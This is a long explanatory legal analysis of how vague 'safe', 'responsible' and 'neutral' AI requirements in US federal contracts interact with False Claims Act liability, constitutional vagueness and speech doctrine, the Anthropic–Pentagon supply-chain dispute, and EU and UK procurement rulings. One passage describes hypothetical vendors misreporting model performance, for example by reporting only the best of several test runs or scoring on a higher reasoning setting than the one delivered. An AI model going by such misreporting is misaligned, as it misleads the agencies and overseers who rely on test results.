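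To win, the government or the whistleblower must prove that the claim was false or misleading, that the vendor knew, and that the falsehood was material, meaning it would tend to affect the decision to pay. To collect damages, they must also prove that the falsehood caused a loss.

### Can "trustworthy" be false?

Suppose vendor A tells the agency that its chatbot is trustworthy and that the chatbot gave 15 wrong answers to 1,000 test questions. A court can check the number of wrong answers against A's logs. The claim that the chatbot is trustworthy is closer to an opinion, which is hard to prove false unless A did not believe it.

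The meaning of such words can also depend on which agency is buying. The Energy Department defines responsible AI by qualities such as fairness and transparency. According to *Flag On The Field*, a commentary by the law firm McCarter & English, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy uses "Responsible AI" for models with no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and no usage policies that limit lawful military applications. A model that refuses some lawful military requests might be responsible by the Energy Department's definition but not by the Pentagon's.

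A true statement can still be fraudulent if it leaves out too much. In *Escobar*, a Massachusetts clinic billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program, for counselling a teenager who later died. According to her parents' lawsuit, only one of the five professionals who treated her had the proper licence. The clinic's invoices used codes for services such as family therapy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such codes were misleading half-truths if the clinic concealed that its staff were unqualified. The Court compared them to a job applicant's résumé that lists "retirement" for years the applicant spent in prison for bank fraud. It sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the clinic was liable.

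The half-truth rule would apply to a vendor that reports only its best test result. If A ran the same test five times and reported only the run with 15 errors, it would be giving an accurate figure but implying that it had no worse results. A would have a similar problem if it got the score with the model on its highest reasoning setting and then delivered the chatbot on a cheaper one without saying so.

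It is less clear whether an invoice that says only "chatbot service, July" can be false. The Court required "specific representations about the goods or services" in the case before it, and left open whether every request for payment implies that the vendor has followed the contract. Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro write in *Escobar at Ten* that the decision "continues to baffle litigants and courts alike". A whistleblower with only such an invoice might look for a false statement in A's original offer instead. *Escobar* cites an older case in which the Court found fraud because contractors had rigged their bids and the government would never have paid had it known.

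### What the vendor believed

A vendor acts "knowingly" if it knows that its information is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the risk that it is false. The government doesn't have to prove specific intent to defraud.

For some years, vendors in parts of the country could escape liability by pointing to an ambiguous rule. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), whistleblowers accused pharmacies of overcharging Medicare and Medicaid by leaving widely offered discounts out of the "usual and customary" prices they had to report. A federal appeals court held that what the pharmacies believed at the time did not matter. It ruled for them because their reading of the phrase was objectively reasonable and no authoritative guidance contradicted it.

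The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning, vacated the rulings and sent the cases back, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act’s Knowledge Requirement* (2023). The test is mainly what a company believed when it submitted the claim, so a reasonable interpretation its lawyers devise later does not protect it. The pharmacies had argued that contractors need fair notice of what an ambiguous rule requires, but the Court held that a company can be found to have known its claims were false even if the rule was ambiguous.

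Suppose A honestly understood "free of harmful bias" to mean free of demeaning language and built filters to achieve that. A would not have committed fraud even if a judge later decided that the phrase required equal accuracy for every group of claimants. But if A's internal emails showed that its managers believed the clause required equal accuracy, knew the chatbot fell short and billed anyway, the ambiguity would not protect A.

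A can still use the ambiguity to contest falsity. The Supreme Court did not decide what "usual and customary" means. If a judge concludes that "free of harmful bias" refers only to language, A's claim was true, even if its managers feared it was false.

The word "safe" creates a different problem because AI developers routinely write about their own models' failures. If a vendor told the agency that its model was safe, a whistleblower could quote an engineer who wrote "this isn't safe." The vendor's best protection is to have disclosed the same weakness in its model card, since an agency can hardly claim that the vendor deceived it about a risk described there.

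### What the label "material" changes

OMB says in its memorandum that agencies should label relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", and the Energy Department's clause does so. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that a vendor that fails such a requirement risks contract termination, a ban on future contracts, and False Claims Act liability. But the label alone cannot establish fraud. In *Escobar*, the U.S. Supreme Court called such a label "relevant, but not automatically dispositive", and said a minor breach is not material.

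In the Court's first example, a company that sells the government guns knows that they have to shoot, even if the contract never says so. In its second, a contract for health services requires American-made staplers. The government's lawyers argued that a contractor who used foreign staplers and billed without mentioning them would violate the Act. The Court rejected that as an "extraordinarily expansive view of liability".

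A false error rate for the benefits chatbot would be like the guns that don't shoot, while a missing user tutorial would be more like the staplers. OMB's memorandum covers both disclosures, so an agency could give them the same label, but a court would probably find that only the false error rate was material.

The agency's behaviour can matter more than the label it gives a requirement. If it pays a claim in full while knowing that the vendor broke a requirement, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material. If the benefits agency confirms the 40 harmful answers and then pays the full $750,000 for the month, A could cite that payment in its defence. Every current model gives some wrong answers, and agencies that keep paying for those models weaken any argument that each untruthful answer is material.

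The reporting systems that OMB requires agencies to set up could therefore help either side. McCarter & English suggest that reports from federal users could increase a vendor's risk of liability under the Act. That is likely if the reports reveal something the vendor hid. But if officials read the reports and keep paying, their payments become evidence for the vendor. The Energy Department's clause lets its officials withhold payment instead if the vendor does not correct the problem in time.

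The label may be more useful for proving knowledge. Fraud requires that the vendor knew the requirement mattered to the decision to pay, and a clause stating that it matters makes this knowledge harder to deny.

### How large is the loss?

Even a proven lie may lead to a small recovery, because the Act triples only the loss that the lie caused. If the agency has paid four invoices on A's order, totaling $3 million, its loss depends on what it would have done if it had known the truth.

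| If the agency had known the truth | Its loss over four months | Tripled |
|---|---|---|
| It would have bought nothing, and the chatbot was worthless to it | $3 million | $9 million |
| It would have refused to pay the $1.4 million premium for A's safety | about $467,000 | $1.4 million |
| It would have deducted only the share of July's fee for 40 bad answers | $1,500 | $4,500 |

The penalties are extra. The $9 million figure would be hard to justify for a chatbot that usually answered correctly. The premium is a more plausible measure of damages if A's false statement was about the safety framework that persuaded the agency to pay more. An award memo explaining why the extra safety was worth the price would then help prove causation as well as defend the award.

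### Why the government wins cybersecurity settlements

No False Claims Act settlement or judgment over statements about an AI system's safety or performance appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. Whistleblowers file their suits under seal, so some may be pending. The amount of money at stake has also grown. *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) notes that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal 2022 and 2023.

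Cybersecurity is the nearest comparison. In January 2026, a Justice Department official said the department had recovered $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements the previous year (McLean, *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory*). That is still a small part of total False Claims Act recoveries, which reached a record $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, including $5.7 billion related to health care (A&O Shearman, *DOJ Reports Record $6.8B in False Claims Act Recoveries*, 2026).

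Many defence contractors must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version used in the Pentagon's CMMC certification program has 110 requirements in 14 families, according to the Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each control it lacks, according to McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*. The lowest possible score is −203. The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, part of the federal regulations, allows partial credit only in limited cases, such as multi-factor authentication.

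| Contractor | What it claimed | What the government pointed to | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP (2025) | A score of 104 | A consultant's score of −142 | $4.6 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation (2025) | A score of 98 for the whole campus | No campus-wide system existed | $875,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing (2025) | Compliance with contract rules | No security plan for a system used on 29 contracts and subcontracts | $8.4 million |
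| LOGZONE (2026) | A score of 110 | The government's own score of −170 | $507,144 |

MORSECORP's case also shows how a score can help prove knowledge. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the consultant told the company its real score in July 2022. The company did not correct the official record until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. An honest disagreement about a few controls could not explain a score of −142, because at least 51 of the 110 controls would have to be missing even if each carried the maximum deduction.

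Georgia Tech's score was allegedly false in another way. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the government claimed that the score described a "fictitious" computing environment, not a real system that would handle the protected information. The government also alleged that submitting a score was a condition of winning the contracts, which would help show that the score mattered.

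One of the regulations in Raytheon's contracts requires "adequate security", which is as vague as "safe AI", but the same rules also required a written security plan. According to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*, the government alleged that Raytheon had no such plan for the system. The government could therefore base its case on the missing plan instead of a score or an argument about how much security was adequate.

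The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* reports that LOGZONE gave itself a perfect self-assessment, but the Pentagon's contract management agency checked it and found otherwise. According to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026), $253,572 of the settlement was restitution, so LOGZONE paid exactly double that sum, not triple.

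MORSECORP admitted the main facts, but the other three settlements resolved only allegations. No court had to decide in any of these settlements whether the security failures were material, so they are better evidence of what the government can persuade a contractor to pay than of what it could prove at trial.

### What could be counted in an AI contract

Current AI rules have no equivalent of the 110 controls, but they do require or allow agencies to collect statements that someone could check.

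| What the vendor tells the agency | Evidence that could prove it false or misleading | Suitable for a fraud case? |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score in a system card | Logs showing a lower score, or a different model or setting | Yes |
| The results of its bias tests | Worse results that it left out | Yes |
| A description of its safety filters or red-teaming | No such filter, or no record of the tests | Yes |
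| A notice that an update made answers less accurate | An internal report showing a much larger drop | Yes, if the notice understates the change |
| Annual confirmation that the system still complies | No test behind the confirmation | Possibly |
| "Safe" or "trustworthy" | An admission that it did not believe this | Seldom |

The annual confirmation in the Energy Department's clause partly closes the gap that GSA's notice rule leaves for contractors that never test their updates. Failing to test does not by itself make a contractor's silence false, but a contractor that confirms compliance without testing anything may be acting in reckless disregard of the truth.

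An agency would find it harder to prove an AI score false than a cybersecurity score. To check a cybersecurity score, the Pentagon can send an assessor to look for the same 110 controls that the contractor claimed. If the benefits agency runs its own bias test and gets a worse result than A reported, A may still have reported its result honestly, because different tests of the same trait often disagree. To prove A's score false, the agency would need to repeat A's test with the same model and settings, or find A's original logs.

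The Pentagon may eventually create something more comparable. Its January strategy ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, and section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorization act calls for an AI security framework that McCarter & English describe as a "CMMC for AI/ML". The framework would cover physical and cyber security, so a vendor could meet all its requirements and still sell a chatbot that gives claimants the wrong deadline.

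### Is the exposure fair?

In NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*, procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman called liability under the Act "a huge penalty for something that I think is such a mushy framework". She was discussing the June draft of GSA's clause, which required models to be truthful and neutral. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google and OpenAI, said that without clear definitions, contractors would face "an impossible performance standard". BSA pointed out that language models are probabilistic, so no vendor can guarantee accurate answers.

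Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, told NOTUS, "I think they totally understand what the contract means." He conceded that the government needs to learn more about how to enforce neutrality.

GSA's final clause requires only reasonable efforts, which addresses much of the industry's complaint about accuracy. The knowledge requirement also protects vendors that make honest mistakes. But those protections may come too late for a vendor that cannot afford to defend a lawsuit, and the prospect of triple damages can push a company to settle a weak case against it.

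Vendors also have reason to worry about political uses of the Act. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the administration's efforts to use it for "policy and political goals". Ward & Berry's *DOJ Announces First FCA Settlement Secured Under its Civil Rights Fraud Initiative* (2026) reports that IBM agreed in April 2026 to pay about $17 million over allegedly false certifications of compliance, the first settlement under a Justice Department initiative to enforce civil rights law through the Act. A department that wanted to punish a developer for a "woke" model might try to bring a similar case over the developer's statement about neutrality.

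The argument for keeping the exposure is strongest for factual disclosures. Agencies often can't see how a vendor got its test results, so they rely on what the vendor reports. If the contract remedy is worth $1,500, A has little reason to report a bad result that might cost it a $9 million order. Even with the Act in force, MORSECORP left a false score in place for 11 months after its consultant's warning.

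Liability could still make disclosures less useful. OMB requires agencies to ask for a model, system or data card but does not say which test scores the card must contain. A cautious lawyer might advise A to leave out the error rate and describe the chatbot as "designed with safety in mind", because a whistleblower could disprove a number much more easily than that phrase.

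## Can vagueness itself make a requirement unlawful?

A court can strike down a vague law even if everyone had a chance to ask what it meant. This rule comes from the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A law fails if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. A criminal statute against selling "unsafe" AI might well fail that test. A requirement in a government purchase is much harder to challenge this way, because nobody has to sell to the government.

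### Subjective criteria for art grants

In 1990, after a controversy over publicly funded photographs, Congress told the National Endowment for the Arts to judge grant applications on artistic merit while considering "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs. Karen Finley and three other performance artists sued, arguing that the provision was vague and discriminated against certain viewpoints. They won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against them eight to one in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998).

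Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, conceded that the terms were opaque and might be too vague for a criminal law. But she reasoned that when the government acts as a patron rather than as a sovereign, "the consequences of imprecision are not constitutionally severe". An artist who guesses wrong about decency loses only a grant. O'Connor also thought the artists' argument would endanger every government scholarship or grant awarded for "excellence".

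The Court read the provision to mean that the endowment had to consider decency but could still fund indecent art. O'Connor also warned that the Court would face a different case if the endowment used subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured viewpoints.

Her reasoning applies easily to choosing a winning bidder. An agency buying a chatbot has at least as much reason to use its judgment as an agency funding art, and "approach to safe and responsible AI" is no vaguer than "excellence". A losing bidder also has trouble showing that it lost anything the Fifth Amendment protects, since it never had a right to the contract.

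The reasoning is weaker when applied to the resulting contract. A vendor that lies about complying with the Energy Department's neutrality clause could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, and a government seeking those damages is no longer acting only as a customer. The government would answer that the vendor chose to sign the contract. It could add that an honest misreading is not fraud, which removes much of the unfairness of an unclear rule.

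### Speech outside the contract

The government has less freedom to use its money to control what a company says outside the funded work. In 2003 Congress authorized billions of dollars for private organizations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, on the condition that they not spend the money on promoting prostitution and that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the policy requirement. Congress could decide what its own money paid for, but it could not make a group profess a belief that would also bind it in work it funded itself. Rhodes summarizes the rule in *Speech, Subsidies, and Traditions* as barring funding limits that regulate a private organization's speech outside the funded project.

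That boundary is hard to draw for a language model. If the benefits agency asks for a chatbot that never comments on politics, it is describing the product it wants and arguably choosing its own words, since the chatbot answers claimants on its behalf. But GSA's clause requires reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model, and many developers train one model for all their customers. A developer that had to retrain its public model to keep a federal contract could argue that the clause controls its speech outside the contract.

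The government could reply that any specification may affect a supplier's other products. Developers can also make separate versions, as Anthropic has done with its Claude Gov models for national security users. Courts have not settled to what extent a model's answers count as its developer's speech. The developer would have a much stronger case if an agency demanded a company-wide pledge against "woke" AI, or rated an offer lower because of an executive's blog post.

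### The certification on diversity programs

The closest modern test of a vague contract condition backed by fraud liability concerns diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In January 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders that told agencies to add a certification to every contract and grant. Recipients must certify that they run no programs promoting DEI that violate federal anti-discrimination law, and must agree that compliance with that law is material to payment under the False Claims Act. The orders also told agencies to end "equity-related" grants and contracts and to plan enforcement against private organizations.

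The City of Baltimore and two academic associations sued in Maryland. They argued that recipients could not tell which programs the administration considered unlawful, and so would abandon lawful ones and stop talking about them. In February 2025 Judge Adam Abelson blocked all three provisions. Constangy's *Court lifts nationwide injunction on Trump’s DEI orders* reports that he thought two provisions probably violated free speech and due process rights, but faulted the certification only on free speech grounds. Although he was receptive to vagueness arguments, he did not rely on one against the certification, perhaps because it refers to existing law.

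Other district judges disagreed about the certification. A judge in Chicago blocked the Labor Department from imposing it, partly because the government would not explain what it covered. A judge in Washington refused to block the orders in *National Urban League v. Trump* (2025).

The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit suspended Abelson's injunction in March 2025 and vacated it on 6 February 2026, according to Segal's *What 4th Circ. Approved DEI Ban Means for Employers* (2026). JD Supra's *The Fourth Circuit Rejects Facial Challenges to Executive Orders Addressing DEI Initiatives* notes that the court closely followed the Washington decision. The challengers had brought a facial challenge, attacking the provisions as written before the government had applied them to anyone in particular. As written, the certification covers only programs that break anti-discrimination law, and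 nobody has a right to run such programs.

JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit’s Narrow Ruling on Anti-DEI Executive Orders* notes that the court did not define "unlawful DEI" or approve the administration's view of it. Organizations can still challenge a particular act of enforcement. The ruling concerned only the preliminary injunction, so the case was due to return to the district court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Anti-DEI Orders to Proceed as Appeals Court Ends Block*. Three days after the decision, the government notified the Ninth Circuit of it because that court was considering one of the other provisions (U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026)).

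A vendor that objects to an AI neutrality clause would probably face the same obstacle and have to wait until the government withheld money or accused it of fraud. By then it might prefer to settle, as IBM did over its own certifications. But the vendor would have one advantage over the DEI challengers, because "ideological dogma" has no body of law behind it comparable to the decades of statutes and judgments that give content to "anti-discrimination law".

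### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract term that would let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both sides' terms were open-ended. "Lawful" depends on statutes that, in Anthropic's view, Congress had not written with AI surveillance in mind, and "mass surveillance" has no obvious threshold.

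In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude under a law meant for companies essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

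Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review one of the designations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

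| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement, and the designation under a 2010 law | The designation under a 2018 law |
| Statutory risk | An "adversary" may "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
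| Free speech | The government retaliated unlawfully | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing first | Notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |

The statutory wording explains much of the difference. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the district court's reading of the narrower 2010 law. But under the 2018 law it held that the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the majority counted this as a power to "manipulate" it. Almost any AI developer has the same power. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have read "manipulate" in light of neighbouring words such as "sabotage", limiting it to deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's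 demands or risk the same label.

The Pentagon had a harder time defending its reasons in California. An internal memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government offered no evidence that the company could access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. The only factor it identified as unique to Anthropic was a lack of "trust", based partly on the company's criticism in the press. If an agency excludes a developer as untrustworthy, a court will probably ask what the developer did to lose its trust.

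### What a retaliation claim requires

To prove retaliation in the California court, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech substantially motivated the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

The district court relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the internal memo listed the company's statements to the press as a reason for concern. The day after the designation, the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic about the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", which does not fit well with suspecting the company of sabotage.

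The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the company's refusal had caused the exclusion. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) draws a similar distinction, arguing that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing its speech. But it also treats the officials' remarks about Anthropic's "woke" views as evidence of an unlawful motive.

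The two rulings can be partly reconciled, because the district court reviewed much broader measures. A ban on selling Claude to agencies with no role in defence is hard to explain as a response to a dispute over military use. But a vendor that openly rejects a term gives the agency a lawful explanation for dropping that vendor. An open-ended term makes that explanation easy to find, because if the Pentagon insists on "all lawful uses", a vendor that sets any safety limit has rejected the term.

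Courts would give ordinary procurement decisions more deference than they gave the measures challenged in California. When the government ends a contract or declines to award one, courts weigh its interests as a customer against the contractor's right to speak. The district court held that this balancing test did not apply to such sweeping measures, but that Anthropic would have prevailed under it anyway. The court also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, so a company that wins a retaliation claim may get a blacklisting lifted and still receive no work.

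The case also shows when due process begins to protect a vendor. The district court found that Anthropic had suffered public stigma and lost its right to compete for government work on equal terms. A bidder that gets a low rating for "safe and responsible AI" in one competition keeps its reputation and its right to bid again. It would have a much stronger due process claim if an agency publicly declared it unsafe and barred it from all future competitions.

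Neither dispute is over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the California ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

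### The duty to publish procurement policies

A vendor can also attack how an agency adopted a requirement. The general law on federal rulemaking exempts government contracts, but a separate statute, 41 U.S.C. 1707, covers procurement. It applies to a policy, regulation, procedure or form that concerns the spending of appropriated funds and has either a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost or administrative impact on contractors. The agency must publish the text, and it must normally take comments for at least 30 days and wait 60 days after publication before putting the measure into effect. In urgent and compelling circumstances it can put the measure into effect sooner, but only temporarily, and it must still invite comments.

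GSA issued its AI clause as a class deviation, but that probably does not exempt the clause from the statute, which covers policies as well as regulations. The clause also looks significant by any ordinary measure because it imposes reporting and testing duties.

GSA's better defence is that it asked for comments. It published the June draft 124 days before the final clause took effect and took comments for nearly seven weeks. A vendor would have to argue that the final text differed too much from the draft. Most of the changes helped vendors, so they could hardly complain about those. The exception is the broader power to suspend a model "at any time". In challenges to ordinary regulations, judges ask whether the public could have anticipated the final wording, and they might do the same here. GSA could reply that both earlier drafts included some power to suspend and that vendors commented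 on the subject.

The Energy Department may be more open to challenge because its May 2026 instruction contains a full contract clause. A vendor could argue that the department violated the statute if it did not first publish the clause for comment. A prospective bidder could make that argument at the Court of Federal Claims before offers are due.

A successful challenge would probably only delay the clause. The department could publish the same wording for comment, consider the responses and reissue the clause a few months later without making "responsible AI" any less vague.

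### The best arguments against each term

A developer's best argument against an "ideological neutrality" requirement is probably that the agency discriminated by viewpoint when enforcing it in a particular case. The executive order already singles out DEI as a dogma. If an agency suspended one model for left-leaning answers but ignored comparable right-leaning answers from a rival model, that would resemble the penalty on disfavoured viewpoints that O'Connor distinguished from ordinary subjective judgment.

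Vagueness would help the developer indirectly, because an agency that relied on its own sense of neutrality, rather than a failing score on a published test, would have little evidence that politics played no part in its decision. But the developer would still need evidence of unequal treatment. The Energy Department's clause is even-handed as written, so a challenge to its wording before anyone had enforced it would probably fail, as the challenge to the DEI certification did.

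The free speech arguments mostly don't apply to a requirement that AI be "safe", because requiring safety doesn't favor one side of a political dispute. They become relevant again if the disagreement is about a developer's own safety limits, as it was for Anthropic. A due process claim is weak if a vendor only received a low score, but stronger if it was publicly banned. If an agency adopts a safety clause for all its purchases without asking for comments, the most promising argument is that it violated its duty to publish the clause for comment.

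None of this would help a bidder that objects to the benefits agency's "shall be safe". The agency wrote that requirement for a single purchase, so it is probably not a policy that the agency had to publish. The Constitution allows the government to be imprecise when it acts as a customer, and the bidder has not lost anything yet. The bidder would still do better to protest before offers are due.

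## Do EU and British procurement rules tolerate less vagueness?

A bidder that challenges "shall be safe" as too vague would have a better chance of winning in the European Union than in the United States, and probably in Britain too. European and British courts ask whether all competent bidders would read a requirement the same way, while GAO asks whether they can compete intelligently and on roughly equal terms. The difference is smaller for a rated factor such as "approach to safe and responsible AI", because European and British judges also allow evaluators some discretion.

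### What Article 67 requires

Public buyers in the EU follow national laws that implement Directive 2014/24/EU. Its Article 67 lets them reward almost any quality in an offer, including social and environmental ones, but limits how they write award criteria, the EU term for evaluation factors.

A criterion must relate to the subject matter of the contract. It can cover how the supplier makes the product, even if the process can't be detected in the finished product, so an agency could give credit for how a developer tested the benefits chatbot. But the directive's preamble rules out criteria about a company's general policies. If the agency gave Bidder A credit just for publishing a safety framework, B could object that the framework describes the company rather than the chatbot. The agency would need to rate what the framework commits A to do for this product.

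A criterion also must not give the buyer "an unrestricted freedom of choice". The buyer must publish specifications that let it verify bidders' claims, and it must check those claims when in doubt. GAO has no general rule like this and normally lets evaluators accept a bidder's claims unless they have reason to doubt them.

### Responsible coffee in North Holland

In the closest European case, the Dutch province of North Holland advertised a contract in August 2008, worth about €760,000, to supply and maintain its coffee and other drinks machines. Suppliers had to meet "the criteria concerning sustainable purchasing and socially responsible business", but the province did not list the criteria. It asked suppliers to explain how they met them and how they made the coffee market more sustainable. Any supplier that failed this requirement would be excluded.

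The European Commission, which can sue member states for breaking EU law, took the Netherlands to court. The Dutch government argued that all reasonably informed companies understood the two phrases and could find plenty about them on the internet. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *European Commission v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2012). It held that a buyer must write its conditions so clearly that all careful and reasonably informed bidders would know exactly what they mean and read them the same way. The buyer must also be able to tell whether an offer meets the conditions. The court found that the province's wording did not meet these requirements.

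The Court thought the province's open question was even less clear than the criteria themselves, because the province had not indicated what information suppliers should give. GAO, by contrast, found CISA's "strong business processes" intelligible because the instructions told bidders what to describe. The two decisions can be partly reconciled, since CISA named a topic (keeping customers satisfied) while North Holland named little more than the goal.

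The Court also relied less on bidders' expertise than GAO, which used FAST's expertise to fill in what CISA had left out. The Court accepted that a buyer may assume bidders are well informed, but only if the buyer has first made its requirements clear.

The coffee clause was a minimum condition for suppliers, so the case is not a direct precedent for a rated safety factor. The Court also found the clause unlawful because the directive then in force had a closed list of ways to assess a supplier's technical ability, and responsible business was not on it. But the Court described the standard of clarity for award criteria in nearly the same words. The 2014 directive, which replaced the one the Court applied, kept the duty of transparency on which the clarity ruling rests.

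### What the Court allowed

The province was free to prefer ethical products. It had offered up to 15 points if ingredients such as milk, sugar and cocoa carried the EKO label for organic food or the Max Havelaar label for fair trade. The Court accepted that fair trade origin could earn points even though it is not a physical property of the sugar. The criterion was also sufficiently linked to the contract because it covered only the ingredients the province was buying, not the suppliers' purchasing in general.

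The mistake was to award points for the labels without listing the standards behind them or accepting other proof that a product met those standards. The province had told bidders in a notice answering their questions that equivalent labels would do. The Court held that such answers may clarify a requirement but cannot change an essential one. (The 2014 directive now lets buyers demand a particular label under certain conditions, so the ruling on labels is partly out of date.)

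An agency could therefore reward "responsible AI" if it listed what it meant by the phrase. But it would be risky to leave "safe" undefined and then announce an accuracy test in reply to a bidder's question, since the test would arguably be a new requirement.

The judgment came too late to change what coffee was supplied during the contract's basic three-year term, which had ended by the time of the ruling in May 2012. Maas International had won the contract in December 2008. But the case reached court without a losing bidder having to bring it, whereas in the United States only a company with a direct economic stake could have done so.

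### Claims that nobody can check

A clear criterion can still be unlawful if the buyer cannot check bidders' answers. The Court established this in *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), reprinted in the course reader *Public Procurement Compendium* (Gjørtler, 2007). An Austrian public buyer needed about 22.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. It gave a 45% weighting to the amount of renewable electricity each bidder could supply beyond that figure. The buyer admitted that it could not tell how its electricity had been generated, and it did not ask bidders for proof.

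The Court accepted the preference for renewable electricity and its 45% weighting, but held that a buyer breaches equal treatment if it "neither intends, nor is able, to verify" the information on which it awards points. Without verification, a company that exaggerates would beat one that tells the truth.

OMB's memorandum allows US agencies to score the results of vendors' own bias tests. An EU agency that did the same would need some way to check those results, such as the vendor's logs or a test run of its own. It could check in the same way whether outside specialists had red-teamed a chatbot, but to check whether the chatbot was "safe", it would first have to decide what to measure.

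The Austrian criterion also had nothing to do with the contract, because the surplus electricity would go to other customers. Rating developers on their total spending on safety research would be open to the same objection.

The Court held that Austria's buyer could reward renewable electricity even if doing so produced no more of it. A European safety criterion may likewise be lawful even if it makes no bidder that claims to meet it any safer, and the same is true of American criteria.

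If a review body annuls an award criterion, the buyer must cancel the whole competition, because continuing without it would change the rules after bidders had priced their offers. Once the buyer has signed the contract, national law may limit a losing bidder to damages. GAO would more often recommend that the agency rewrite the solicitation or reevaluate the offers.

### Hidden sub-criteria

Bidder B's complaint about outside red-teaming would raise a slightly different question in the EU. In *Lianakis* (2008), evaluators for a Greek municipality had set weightings and sub-criteria after the bids arrived. The Court of Justice held that a buyer cannot use weightings or sub-criteria that bidders did not know about in advance. In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), however, the court held that a buyer need not publish its detailed scoring method and that evaluators must have some leeway.

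B would have a strong case if the evaluators had set aside ten points for outside red-teaming without telling bidders. If they had only cited the lack of red-teaming as one reason to doubt B's approach, the agency could defend that as ordinary judgment, much as it would at GAO.

### The bidder on the Clapham omnibus

British courts inherited the European test and have applied it more leniently. In 2010 a Scottish health agency invited bids for medical services. Healthcare at Home, which already supplied them, lost and sued. Its witnesses testified that they had understood the criteria differently from the winner.

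The trial judge, Lord Hodge, thought it unrealistic to expect a buyer to write criteria so detailed that two reasonable people could never disagree about their meaning. The appeal court in Edinburgh agreed that the criteria were clear enough, but it put the test more strictly. Under its test, criteria fail if a well-informed and diligent bidder could "understandably and plausibly" read them in different ways, though one competent company's differing interpretation is not conclusive.

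The UK Supreme Court dismissed Healthcare at Home's final appeal. In *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency*, Lord Reed (2014) compared the "reasonably well-informed and normally diligent" bidder to the reasonable man on the Clapham omnibus, a legal fiction that English judges have long used to describe a standard of conduct. Since this bidder is hypothetical and cannot give evidence, the judge reads the documents and decides what it would have understood.

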